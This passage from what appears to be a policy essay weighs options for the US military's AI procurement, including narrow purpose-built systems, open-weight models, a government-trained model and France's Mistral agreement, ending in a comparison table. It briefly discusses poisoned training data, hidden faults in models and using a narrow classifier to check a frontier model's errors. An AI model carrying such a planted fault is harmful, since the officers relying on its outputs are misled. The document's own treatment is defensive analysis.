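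Separation would mean building systems for particular military jobs, with data that the military controls. This is close to how Project Maven began, and the argument for separation is strong for such narrow tasks. If someone poisoned the training images, for example, the department could search every one of them. The contract would still have to guarantee it access to the data and training records, because a defence contractor could withhold them just as OpenAI could.

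The argument is much weaker for general language work. A model that can summarise any report or write any program has to learn from an enormous amount of text, and the military doesn't have enough of its own. It would have to collect text from the web, which might include poisoned data. Training its own model wouldn't guarantee alignment either, since a government engineer can also apply a training penalty in the wrong place. But the government would have the training records when it tried to work out what had gone wrong.

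The other objection is cost. Reflection has signed computing deals worth $7.3 billion, about nine times the combined ceiling of the Pentagon's four frontier AI awards in 2025. The deals may cover several models and the servers to run them, so the total shouldn't be read as the price of developing Beam alone, but it gives a rough idea of what a newcomer spends to produce a model that is behind the frontier at release. The Pentagon could afford that once, but it would have to keep paying because the model would soon be out of date. It would also be competing for researchers with companies that pay far more.

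Narrow systems cost much less, and some firms want to build them. Stone (2026) reported in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* that generals and combatant commanders began calling small defence AI companies after the department turned against Anthropic. A buyer should check whether such a company is selling a commercial model with a military interface, because that product would have all the risks of the original model and add another company to the supply chain.

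A narrow system could also check a general one. An image classifier trained only on the military's labelled video has much less in common with ChatGPT than Grok does, so it is less likely to make the same mistakes as ChatGPT. If a frontier model identifies a vehicle as a missile launcher and the classifier labels it an ambulance, an officer has a good reason to stop. Nobody seems to have published measurements of how often the two kinds of military system make the same mistakes, but setting up such a check would be easier than building a government-trained rival to ChatGPT.

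### France's agreement with Mistral

In January 2026 France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, a Paris company that makes both open and closed models. The agreement gives the armed forces and several related public bodies access to Mistral's models, software and services, under the supervision of the ministry's AI agency. The models run on French infrastructure.

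This protects France against a foreign government or company that might cut it off, which is a bigger worry for France than for the United States. It does less to reduce alignment risks. Mistral is still a private developer that trains its models largely for other customers, and the location of the servers doesn't show whether a model has a hidden fault. Working closely with one domestic company may give the ministry better access to engineers and records. The full contract doesn't appear to be public, so outsiders can't check whether it guarantees that access or lets the ministry refuse a new version. France also accepts some of the dependence on a single supplier that Michael called irresponsible.

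The United States already has domestic suppliers, so it would gain little by copying the French arrangement. Its main choices differ most in how much the department would know about the training and how much capability it would give up:

| Option | Control of updates | Knowledge of training | Capability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models from several developers | Depends on who runs each one, but the department can switch | What each developer chooses or agrees to disclose | The best available | Fees, plus testing and connecting every model |
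| An American open-weight model, used as released | Full | Usually little, despite having the weights | About six months behind | Servers and staff, with little or nothing for the model |
| An open-weight model that the department retrains | Full | Good for the retraining, little for what came before | Could be better on chosen tasks and worse on others | The same, plus specialists and new tests |
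| A purpose-built system for one task | Full, if the contract provides for it | Nearly complete, if the contract secures the data and records | Potentially high on that task, none outside it | Moderate, but the department pays again for each task |
| A general model that the government trains | Full | Complete records, though nobody could check all the web text | Probably well behind | Billions of dollars, repeatedly |
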